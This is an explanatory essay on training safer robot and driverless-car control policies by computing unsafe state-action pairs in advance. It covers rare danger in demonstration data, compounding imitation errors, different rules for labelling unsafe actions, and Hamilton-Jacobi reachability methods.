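# Generating Unsafe Training Examples in Advance for Safer Control Policies

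## Control policies and why their training data contains little danger

A control policy is a program that chooses a machine's next action from its current state. Policies steer driverless cars, move robot arms and keep drones level, and many are now neural networks trained on recorded behaviour. The recordings seldom show danger, because whoever produced them was trying to avoid it. So a policy can be deployed with almost no training in the situations where a wrong action does the most harm. One proposed remedy, here called analytic generation, is to define what counts as unsafe beforehand, compute combinations of state and action that lead to it, and use them in training. The usual alternative, discovery by testing, is to run the policy in a simulator or in the world, record where it fails, and repair it.

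### A car and an obstacle

Take a car closing on a stopped truck. The *state* is the information the policy works from, here just the gap *d* to the truck and the speed *v*. An *action* is something the policy can command, here an acceleration *a*, negative for braking. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Over a short time step Δt they are roughly

d_next = d − v·Δt and v_next = v + a·Δt.

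The policy is a function π that returns an action for every state, a = π(d, v). Applying the policy and the dynamics in turn produces a trajectory. A *constraint* is a condition that must never fail, such as keeping the gap at one metre or more. If the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so at a gap of 20 metres it hasn't broken the constraint yet but is certain to. Researchers call such a state *infeasible*.

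*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a constraint as a function h of the state that is positive when the state breaks the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. For the car, h = 1 − d. A hard constraint requires h to be zero or negative at every point of the trajectory, not just on average.

Real states contain more than two numbers. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an indoor robot whose state consists of laser range readings, the distance and direction to its goal, and its current forward and turning speeds. Its action is a pair of new speeds.

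### Learning from a demonstrator, learning from a score

In imitation learning, the policy learns from demonstrations. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the network to predict what a person did in each state, adjusting it until it gives those actions a high probability. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes an early example from around 1990, a network called ALVINN that took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and put out a steering direction. A person drove a converted Chevrolet van at about four miles an hour for five minutes while the network trained on the person's steering. It could then drive that road, and stretches it had not seen, at up to 20 miles an hour. Current robot models such as π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, also learn from demonstrations, but with much larger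 networks.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score, the reward. The policy tries actions, and training makes those that led to more total reward more likely. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the robot receives a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for a collision, and at other steps a small reward in proportion to how much closer it gets to the goal. The penalty has an effect only if the data includes collisions, so a robot learning by trial and error has to have some. For this reason, Xue and colleagues consider ordinary reinforcement learning too risky for high-stakes work. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the risk by learning from a fixed set of recordings, but it gives the policy no experience of situations missing from them.

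A simulator can generate demonstrations in bulk, and it lets a reinforcement learner crash thousands of times using only computing time. It also tracks the exact position of every object, which makes it easy to check whether an action broke a constraint. But a simulator can be hard to build. Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road scenes and gave this up partly because multilane and off-road driving would have needed prohibitively complex scene generators. For cars, the hard part today is modelling how other road users behave. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that errors in these models open a gap between simulated and real driving.

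### Where the dangerous examples go

Some dangerous situations never occur during demonstrations because the demonstrators are competent. Pomerleau noticed that a person who steers down the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back to it. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a follow-up on ALVINN, adds that a typical four-minute training drive contained few if any passing cars, and that the network could steer erratically when one appeared. Other dangerous situations do occur, but according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, researchers frequently discard failed and near-failed runs or label them only coarsely.

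Operators keep more dangerous examples out of the data by stopping the robot. Xue and colleagues describe a person cutting a run short as the arm nears an obstacle. The final recorded state breaks no constraint, although momentum would have carried the arm into the obstacle a moment later. A training procedure that uses the labels without correction will count that state as safe. This seems worse than missing data, since the label is wrong where accuracy matters.

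Serious crashes are rare on roads. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, estimates that human drivers on the kinds of street it serves have 0.21 crashes with serious injury per million miles, or one in about 4.8 million miles. Its own cars had 0.01 per million, or around three crashes over the 271 million driverless miles it had logged by June 2026. A better driver's records therefore contain fewer of the crashes that would be most useful to learn from. Fatal crashes are even rarer, at about one in 100 million miles for human drivers, according to Liu and Feng.

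The rarity of dangerous events also makes training noisier once the data has been collected. Training adjusts a network by averaging, over many samples, an estimate of which way to change each parameter. Liu and Feng consider the case where only a fraction ρ of samples carries any information about safety and the rest contribute noise that averages to zero. They prove that leaving out the uninformative samples cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ, under an independence assumption they think plausible early in training. If one sample in a million is informative, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million. The first remedy they propose is therefore to train only on the rare events. They warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car avoided a crash.

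Danger is missing from demonstrations and road logs, which are recorded while people or a good system are in charge. It is easy to find by running a mediocre policy somewhere harmless, such as a simulator. For *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran π0.5 on 85 simulated manipulation tasks and kept all 124,354 runs, of which 85,969 failed. Most of their failure categories concern botched work, such as a slipped grip, rather than harm, but harm is easy to produce too. For *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), researchers put π0.5 in scenes crowded with objects it was supposed to avoid, without instructing it to avoid them, and 88.6% of its runs contained at least one violation. They collected the runs themselves because they knew of no manipulation dataset with enough information to label moments reliably as safe or unsafe.

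### How small errors leave the data behind

Missing examples would matter less if a policy stayed in the states its demonstrator visited. Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of a wrong action at each step. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the other 63% of runs it makes at least one mistake, which changes the next state. If the policy is driving a car, the car may now be half a metre left of where the demonstrator would have been. The camera image there looks unlike the training images, so the 1% figure no longer applies.

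*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on a policy's mistakes. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because an early error can lead to mistakes at every later step. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 mistakes, one at every step, whereas errors that didn't affect later states would average one per run. The bound describes the worst case, but some problems do reach it.

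Compounding errors can be worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof constructs two systems with different dynamics and different experts, and gives the learner too little data to tell which one it is in. A policy that copies the expert well enough in one system destabilises the other. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, as many current robot models do, can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations cover the states widely enough. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid it. The proof also assumes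 that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, and analytic generation would provide that knowledge.

How much the lack of dangerous examples harms a policy depends on how unfamiliar the surroundings are. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate successful runs in one simulated room. It collided in 5% of test runs in that room, 3% in a second environment and 31% in a third.

Collecting more of the same data may not solve the problem. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples of driving were still too few for plain cloning to handle complex situations, so they added synthetic disturbances and penalties for undesirable events. Pomerleau had done something similar with less data. He computed 14 more images from each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as though the van had strayed. He then used a simple steering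 model to work out how to bring the van back, so nobody had to drive badly to produce these examples.

### Safe demonstrations, unsafe policies

In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing a policy only behaviour that respects a constraint is enough to make the policy respect it. They collected 300 successful demonstrations of each of four tasks on a simulated two-armed robot. They set the limits for each of the twelve arm joints at its lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so all the training data fell within the limits. They then fine-tuned π0.5 and Fast-WAM (which also learns to predict video frames during training) on the demonstrations and ran each model for 100 new episodes per task. A step counted as safe only if every joint was within its limits.

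| Task | π0.5: steps inside position limits | π0.5: task success | Fast-WAM: steps inside position limits | Fast-WAM: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift pot | 83.6% | 100% | 15.1% | 100% |
| Place shoe | 20.4% | 90% | 5.9% | 93% |
| Hang mug | 64.6% | 21% | 39.7% | 42% |
| Place empty cup | 37.0% | 90% | 31.3% | 98% |
| Mean | 51.4% | 75.3% | 23.0% | 83.3% |

When Ma and colleagues added limits on joint speed, also taken from the demonstrations, the means fell to 48.1% and 20.0%. A model's success at a task did not indicate how often it kept to the limits. Both models were worst at hanging the mug, but Fast-WAM kept to the limits more often on that task than on any other.

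These violations are less alarming than they sound. A joint outside its limits has moved beyond the range covered by the demonstrations, but it has not necessarily hit anything. The limits are also very tight. For the shoe task, seven of the 24 limits are exactly zero, probably because the joint starts from rest there, and the slightest error in one direction then counts as a violation. A rollout also fails if any one of the twelve joints strays, so if the joints strayed independently, a 51% score would correspond to each joint staying within its limits about 95% of the time. Still, neither network learned the edge of the permitted region from data that lay wholly within it.

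The experiment does not show whether unsafe examples would have taught the policies where the limits are. Ma and colleagues' remedy uses no unsafe examples. It builds the limits into action generation, during both training and use, and it kept every step within them.

### The argument in six premises

Xue and colleagues make parts of the case for analytic generation in robotics, and Liu and Feng make parts of it for cars. The full case depends on all of the following points.

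1. Danger is missing from the data on which engineers train control policies.
2. People can state some dangers beforehand, without waiting for a policy to run into them.
3. From such a statement, and a model or other prior knowledge, they can generate unsafe state-action pairs affordably.
4. Training on those pairs makes a policy safer.
5. The gain holds in the real world, where the model is partly wrong and the list of dangers is incomplete.
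6. The whole procedure costs less than finding the same dangers by testing.

The evidence so far mostly concerns the first premise, and supports it for demonstrations and road logs. If the sixth premise is false, analytic generation may still be worth using as an addition to testing, but there is no case for it if the fourth is false.

The rival view is that only testing shows where a particular policy fails. Ross and colleagues point out that the states a policy visits depend on the policy, and that when the dynamics are complex and unknown, the only way to sample those states is to run it. On this view, a list of dangers drawn up beforehand will include some the policy would never meet and omit unusual states that its own mistakes lead to. It is therefore better to run the policy, or to test it against an adversary, as Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) do with hostile simulated traffic in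 *FREA*, and to focus training on the dangers that arise. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, runs the policy, asks an expert for the right action in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Ma and colleagues' results lend this view some support. Two networks trained on the same 300 demonstrations of lifting a pot both lifted it every time, but one was inside the limits on 84% of its steps and the other on 15%.

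## What makes a state-action pair unsafe

To generate unsafe examples, engineers need a rule for deciding whether an action in a given state is unsafe. Researchers use at least three. Under a *one-step* rule, a state-action pair is unsafe if the next state could violate a safety constraint. Under a *no-escape* rule, it is unsafe if nothing the machine does afterwards can prevent a violation. Under a *probability* rule, it is unsafe if a violation is too likely. The same pair can be unsafe under one rule and safe under another, and some rules require more knowledge to apply than others.

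### Looking one step ahead

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the one-step rule. Its labelling function U(s, a) equals 1 if taking action *a* in state *s* has any chance of producing an unsafe state at the next step, and 0 otherwise. In Frozen Lake, one of its test problems, an agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. Standing next to a hole and stepping towards it is an unsafe pair. An engineer can write that condition as a line of code and apply it to every square without recording any falls.

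On this grid the rule is sufficient, because an agent beside a hole has no momentum and can step somewhere else. A policy that never picks an unsafe action therefore never falls in. Anisimov and colleagues assume that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one. But the labels must cover the squares the policy crosses. When they retrained a policy on a second lake without any safeguard, it still chose a safe action in 88% of the dangerous squares of the first lake, but only 10% of its runs there avoided the holes.

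Cars violate the assumption, because they can get into infeasible states, such as 20 metres from a stopped truck at 20 m/s.

### Looking for a way out

The no-escape rule deals with momentum by considering the whole future. Xue and colleagues write it with the constraint function h, which is positive when a state breaks the constraint:

Q_h(s, a) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t),

where the trajectory starts in *s* with action *a* and follows the policy π from then on. To evaluate it, pick one policy, follow it and note the largest value that h ever takes. Then do the same for every other policy and keep the smallest result. If even that number is above zero, every possible continuation breaks the constraint, and the pair is unsafe. In an infeasible state, every action is unsafe in this sense.

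Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, reduce this to a yes-or-no label and define it recursively. A pair is unsafe if the current state already breaks the constraint, or if the action leads to a state in which every action is unsafe. Labelling every pair unsafe also satisfies this definition, but they prove that any other solution marks out a region in which the machine can stay safe forever. Since a list of dangers isn't always enough to determine the labels, they also give their algorithm some states known to be safe, to steer it away from labelling everything unsafe.

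Now suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and makes a new decision every half second. The gap *d* must not fall below zero, so h = −d. Over a step this long, the change in speed affects the distance covered, so the gap after the step is d − v·Δt − ½a·Δt². At full braking, the car needs v²/16 metres to stop.

| Action for the next 0.5 s | Gap afterwards | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Q_h | One-step rule | No-escape rule |
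|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 19.75 m | 21 m/s | 27.6 m | +7.8 m | safe | unsafe |
| Coast | 20 m | 20 m/s | 25 m | +5 m | safe | unsafe |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m | 16 m/s | 16 m | −5 m | safe | safe |

Here Q_h is the stopping distance minus the gap, which is how far past the wall the car would need to travel to stop. Two of the three actions are unsafe, although the car has hit nothing and won't for more than a second. If it coasts and then brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the wall 1.9 seconds after the decision to coast, still moving at about 9 m/s. A deceleration of at least 3.8 m/s² is enough for the first half second, provided that full braking follows.

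With the one-step rule, coasting at 20 m/s becomes unsafe only when the gap is under 10 metres, 15 metres past the last point where the car could have stopped. Training examples built this way would show the policy what a crash looks like, but not the decision that caused it. If the infeasible states are added to the list of forbidden ones, the one-step rule gives the same labels as the no-escape rule, at least when each action has a single predictable result. But working out which states are infeasible across a whole state space takes much more computation than checking three actions.

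### How often the labels differ

In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) measured how much looking ahead changes which states of a simulated racing car are labelled unsafe. They sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle, varying the car's heading, speed, sideways slip and rate of turn. Labels based only on the obstacle's shape marked 8.57% of the states unsafe. For a second set of labels, they simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each state for 1.5 seconds and called the state safe if at least one of them kept the car clear. These labels marked 10.95% unsafe. Among the states that the shape labels had marked safe, 2.60% were ones where none of the 22 manoeuvres kept the car clear.

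The second label finds the smallest clearance during each of 22 manoeuvres, then takes the largest of these values. This is the calculation for Q_h with the sign reversed and the 22 manoeuvres used in place of every possible policy. The label can therefore mark a state unsafe because the library lacks a manoeuvre that would have kept the car safe, or mark a state safe because the simulation ends before the car crashes.

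Vamsi and colleagues varied the simulation length and the number of manoeuvres in the library. Extending the simulation from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds raised the share of relabelled states from 2.52% to 2.60%, and running it longer changed nothing. The share fell from 6.53% with a single manoeuvre to 2.61% with eighteen, then levelled off. The full library has eighteen braking manoeuvres (three strengths of braking, each with six ways of steering) and four full-throttle swerves, which apparently saved almost no states that braking could not. The labels are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong because every manoeuvre ran inside a learned dynamics model, whose predicted position was typically 8.5 centimetres off after one second.

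The 2.60% average depends on the speeds sampled. Below 1 m/s, the longer view changed the label of 0.34% of the seemingly safe states, and above 4 m/s it changed 4.37%. At 5 m/s, the unsafe region extended about 1.5 metres in front of the obstacle. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the labels should differ over a much larger region for a full-sized car at road speeds.

They then trained a network on the emergency-manoeuvre labels and used it in a safety filter, a component that changes a planner's action when the action would be unsafe. On 200 obstacle layouts not used for tuning, at 4 m/s, the planner alone collided or left the track 12 times, and with the filter it never did. Successful runs went from 168 to 169, while runs in which the car stalled rose from 20 to 31. Judging by these totals, the filter mostly turned crashes into stalls. That is a good trade on a race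 track, but less clearly so in traffic.

It is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels, because this comparison was between a filter and no filter, and did not include a filter trained on shape labels. A filter built on the wrong vehicle model did far worse than no filter. The trained filter also has an upper speed limit, because at 6 m/s the front tyres lose their grip and the filter steers into the wall.

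### Safe for whom?

Q_h takes the minimum over all policies, so it describes what a perfect driver could still do, and few trained policies are perfect. Suppose a trained policy brakes hard for the next half second but then, for comfort, never brakes at more than 4 m/s². After that half second, the car is 21 metres from the wall at 16 m/s (the table's last row), and it now needs 32 metres to stop. All three actions are therefore unsafe for this policy, including braking hard, which would be safe if a better driver took over afterwards.

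Xue and colleagues separate the two cases by defining two kinds of feasible set. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that policy never breaks the constraint, and the largest feasible set contains the states from which at least one policy never breaks it. The racing experiment gives a rough sense of how much these sets can differ, since a driver with one emergency manoeuvre loses 6.53% of the seemingly safe states and a driver with eighteen loses 2.61%. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) deliberately use the weaker standard in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, where they label an action unsafe if a particular backup policy fails to recover after it. A better backup policy would change some of these labels from unsafe to safe, even though the physical situation stayed the same.

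A pair that is unsafe for the best policy is unsafe for every policy, so an "unsafe" label assigned in advance stays correct whatever policy training produces. A "safe" label holds only if the policy acts correctly afterward. A network that learned only to avoid situations from which no policy could recover might drive right up to the boundary and then brake too gently. Engineers can add a margin by labelling a pair unsafe whenever a mediocre backup policy would fail from it, but this forbids some actions that a competent policy could take safely. Advocates of testing are right that until a policy exists, no one can identify with certainty the pairs that are safe in principle but unsafe for that policy.

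### When the outcome is uncertain

So far each action has had one known result. When gusts of wind, slippery floors or other people can change the result, the probability rule applies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a common setup in which a cost c(s, a) equals 1 when the action leads to a failure, such as a legged robot falling over, and 0 otherwise. If a run ends at its first failure, the expected total cost is the probability of failing. The pair is unsafe if the probability of failing from that point on is above a chosen limit.

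The limit needs a time span, because a 0.01% chance of failure per half-second decision adds up to 51% over an hour. Disturbances with no upper bound, such as noise that follows a bell curve, are worse. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that, given unlimited time, they will push a system out of any bounded safe region with probability 1, because a large enough disturbance eventually arrives. Such disturbances also make the one-step rule useless, since every action then has some chance of causing a failure.

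Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the risks the machine has already taken, which a label attached only to the current state and action can't record. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three steps. The last step carries an unavoidable 10% chance of failure, and at each of the first two the machine can choose between a safe action and one that adds a 10% chance. If the limit is 20%, the machine can take either risky action, for a total risk of 19%, but taking both would exceed the limit, at 27.1%.

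Heck and colleagues then prove that the problem has no complete solution. Suppose a machine is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each room offers one harmless action and one that is certain to fail, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that fails in only one room is acceptable, but one that fails in both is not. A supervisor who sees the machine about to take the failing action in the left room can't tell whether its policy is acceptable, because that depends on what it would have done in the right room. Heck and colleagues show that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no supervisor can stop every unsafe policy without also interfering with a safe one. With a limit of zero, a fixed list of unsafe pairs works again, but it may rule out most actions.

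In practice, researchers accept an approximation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses the worst-case probability of failure from each pair onward and ignores past risk. This gives every pair a fixed label again, but it would also permit both risky actions in the three-step example, because each has a 19% risk when judged separately.

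Their method takes as input which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, and it estimates the transition probabilities from recorded data. By the formula they use, estimating one transition probability to within one percentage point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 recorded uses of that state-action pair. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) also assumes that the possible transitions are known, but its learner estimates the probabilities while it explores. Both methods require running some policy before the labels are accurate, though not necessarily the policy that the labels will be used to train.

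A trained network can replace the count, but it still needs data. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a safety critic, a network trained to estimate the probability of failure for each pair. The paper reports that failures still occurred when the permitted probability was set to zero, mainly because the critic's estimates were poor early in training.

### A driver who may pull out

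The car from the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s on an open road, and another driver is waiting to turn out of a side road 24 metres ahead. If that driver pulls out and blocks the lane, the car can't stop in time, because it needs 25 metres to stop.

Under the no-escape rule, the answer depends on what the calculation assumes about the other driver. If it assumes the driver will wait, the situation counts as safe. If it assumes the driver always makes the worst move, the car has been in an infeasible state since the gap fell below 25 metres. The same would be true of nearly every car that passes an occupied side road at normal speed, so the rule would forbid ordinary driving.

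There are options between these extremes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a supervisor that guarantees at least a set probability of staying safe, rather than certainty, against any adversary whose choices lie within a model. The model becomes more precise as the learner collects data. In the side-road example, the supervisor would plan for the most careless drivers consistent with the evidence.

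An engineer can specify without any data that a car should be able to stop when someone pulls out. But to decide whether 20 m/s at 24 metres is acceptable, the engineer also needs to know how often people pull out in front of an approaching car, and whether they do it less when the car is going fast. That evidence has to come from real traffic, because labels computed from a simulator's model of other drivers would contain that model's errors.

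### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, recorded minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (KQED, *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). If the car had been going 16 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped at about the place where it hit the child.

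Because the state includes the child's position behind the SUV, driving past at 17 mph was an unsafe state-action pair. With nobody behind the SUV, the same action would have been safe, even though the car's sensors might have received the same picture. Mootz and colleagues state formally that if two states produce the same observation, any filter that works from the observation treats them alike, so it is wrong about at least one of them whenever their correct labels differ. A better network helps only if the sensors captured a difference that the earlier network discarded.

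Even when the constraint is exact, a safety filter can fail if its sensors don't measure the constrained quantity. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The training data was labelled accurately, using an infrared camera. A filter that also received infrared images at run time lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed to prevent burning 85% of the time.

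In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. An ordinary camera shows a spill once it happens but gives little warning. With a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one.

Hidden information also changes what a policy learns from generated examples. A program that knows where everything is can label each scene correctly, but the policy then receives identical images with opposite labels. Under the usual training methods, the best it can do is learn how often that image came with danger, so the no-escape rule becomes a probability rule. If an engineer chooses, for convenience, to put a child behind every second parked car, the policy learns that the risk is 50%.

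One way around this is to define danger by what could be hidden. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out everywhere an imaginary vehicle in a blind area could reach, and convert the result into speed limits for the autonomous car. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the idea to a hill crest that may hide a stationary car. A planner with a last-moment filter brakes just in time if the car is there and accelerates again if the road is clear. The proposed planner slows down earlier, so the filter doesn't have to intervene.

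These labels need no data about how often something is hidden, but a machine that follows them must move more slowly. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² with no reaction delay can go 15 mph if it must allow for a pedestrian stepping out three metres ahead, but only 9 mph if the pedestrian might appear one metre ahead. Mootz and colleagues offer a way to measure such restrictions, which is to group situations that look alike to the filter and calculate the share of safe actions that fall in a group with at least one unsafe action. A filter that makes one decision per group must reject at least that share of safe actions to block every recorded unsafe one.

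### Which dangers people can label beforehand

The second premise, that people can state some dangers before a policy runs into them, is easy to accept, but training also requires someone to turn those statements into labels for particular state-action pairs. This is possible for walls, fixed obstacles, joint limits and stopping distances, where the machine can measure the quantities in the constraint and the outcome depends on its own motion. The racing study is the best evidence for this, although its labels came from a learned model of a simulated car.

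For dangers that depend on other people, the premise is only partly true. Engineers can label the worst case in advance and accept a very cautious machine, or they can set a probability limit and first collect data on how people behave. Hidden dangers allow a similar choice. On the first day of a project, engineers can write a rule about what might be behind the SUV, but they need observations of real streets to find out how cautious the rule should be.

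## Computing unsafe pairs from known equations

If engineers know a machine's equations of motion, they can work out which state-action pairs are unsafe before any policy exists. The calculation is simple when the state consists of two or three numbers. With a dozen, they have to approximate it, and the approximation will label some unsafe pairs safe.

### What counts as analytic generation

Three questions help to tell analytic generation from discovery by testing:

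- Does the label come from a rule or from an observed outcome?
- Does the behaviour of the policy in training determine which pairs receive labels?
- Does the work take place in equations, a learned model, a simulator or the world?

| Method | Source of the label | Does the policy in training select the pairs? | Where the work takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work backwards from collisions on a grid | Rule | No | Equations |
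| Simulate a fixed set of manoeuvres from chosen states | Outcome of a short run | No | Equations or a learned model |
| Apply a safety rule to recorded transitions | Rule plus data | No, but some other policy produced the recordings | World or simulator |
| Work backwards from collisions through a policy's own decisions | Rule | Yes | Equations |
| Run the policy and record its crashes | Outcome | Yes | Simulator or world |

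The top row is clearly analytic generation and the bottom row is clearly testing. For the rows in between, the policy's role matters most, because analytic generation is useful for producing examples before the policy exists. Short rollouts in a model therefore count as analytic if an engineer picks the starting states and the manoeuvres. The racing-car labels based on 22 emergency manoeuvres qualify, although each label is the outcome of a simulated run. If the manoeuvres had come from the latest version of a policy in training, the labels would have changed with the policy, and the method would have been closer to testing.

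### Marking states backwards

Suppose a boat is drifting down a wide river, mapped as a grid of squares, towards a barrier five squares wide. At each step the current carries the boat one row downstream, and the boat can steer one square left or right, or go straight. An engineer can find every unsafe pair as follows.

1. Mark every state that breaks the constraint, which here means the five barrier squares.
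2. Add every state whose actions all lead to marked states. In the row just upstream of the barrier, these are the middle three squares. From the squares in front of the barrier's two ends, the boat can still steer around it.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. The next pass adds one square, two rows upstream of the barrier, and the pass after that adds none.
4. List every pair that leads into a marked state.

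The marked squares form a triangle pointing upstream, with four infeasible squares above the barrier. Excluding pairs that start on the barrier, 27 pairs are unsafe. In 15 of these, the boat still had a safe alternative. These seem the most useful for training because they show avoidable mistakes. A rule that looks only one step ahead would find six of them and miss the other nine. It would also find nine unsafe pairs in which the boat can no longer escape.

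In symbols, let U₀ be the set of states where the constraint function h is positive, and let f(s, a) be the next state. Each pass computes

U_{k+1} = U_k ∪ {s : f(s, a) ∈ U_k for every action a}.

This procedure always stops on a finite grid because each pass can only add marks. The unsafe pairs are those for which f(s, a) lies in the final set.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the version of this calculation for continuous states, and it replaces the mark with a number. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) write it for discrete time steps as

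V(s, k) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d), k+1) ).

Here ℓ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and *d* is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a hostile aircraft. At the final step, V is the margin. At every earlier step, V is the smaller of the current margin and V at the next step, assuming the controller picks the best action and the worst disturbance for that action follows. If V is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure. Fixing the first action, instead of choosing the best one, gives a score for each state-action pair.

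The same repetition works when outcomes are random. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, start with all the states that satisfy the constraint. They discard those from which no policy can stay inside the set for N steps with a chosen probability, and repeat until the set stops shrinking. The result includes a list of permitted actions for each state. This is a borderline case for this section because they estimate the dynamics from recorded transitions. The guarantee requires an independent dataset for each backward step.

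### What more variables cost

A 100-by-100 grid of states with three actions has 30,000 pairs, which a laptop can check in a fraction of a second. Six variables at the same resolution give 10¹² states and three trillion pairs. A computer that checks a billion pairs a second would need 50 minutes for each pass and a terabyte of memory to store one byte per state. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, one pass would take about ten billion years. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit for grids at fewer than six variables in most cases.

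Choosing the right variables can make the computation smaller. Two aircraft flying at the same height have six state variables, a position and a heading for each, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, which take three variables. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) computed the three-variable version on a grid of 531,441 points and used the result as the exact answer for the six-variable version too. A six-variable grid with the same spacing would have had about 280 billion points. The paper had no similar shortcut for three vehicles avoiding one another (nine variables) or for the quadrotor, so it had no exact answer to compare with for those systems.

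### Networks in place of grids

A neural network can replace the grid. DeepReach, a 2021 method that several newer ones build on, trains a network to output V for any state and any amount of time remaining. Training picks random states, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the continuous-time version of the equation above, and adjusts the network to reduce that error. The method needs no recorded crashes and doesn't have to store a value for every state.

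Feng and colleagues train their network backwards in time, starting at the final step, where V is known. In one test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate while keeping within speed limits. Their method produced a region covering 3.65% of the state space that they could certify, with high confidence, as having a failure rate of at most 1%. They could not certify any region for the two rival methods. The region is small mainly because gravity is certain to push the quadrotor past its vertical speed limit from most random starting states. The network was also overcautious, labelling as unsafe about 20% of the states from which its own controller succeeded.

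In a problem with 80 state variables, about 2% of the failing states were labeled safe. That problem splits into smaller parts, so an exact answer exists for comparison. This method gets part of its training signal from simulating the controller learned so far, which makes it a little more like testing. However, the starting states come from the whole state space rather than from the controller's own runs.

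The main drawback is the loss of a correctness guarantee. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points out that neural approximations of this kind generally lack one. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) raises the same problem for networks that score state-action pairs, since approximation errors can put unsafe states inside the supposedly safe set. Engineers can try to verify a finished network, but the computation required also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that verifying a fairly small network for a four-variable system could take more than two hours.

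Givens and colleagues tried to make DeepReach underestimate safety rather than overestimate it. DeepReach's training penalises both errors equally, although a value that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe, while one that is too low only limits room to manoeuvre. They changed the network so that it can only subtract from the present safety margin. They also changed the training target so that small errors would still leave the value too low, and added a term that discourages labelling everything unsafe.

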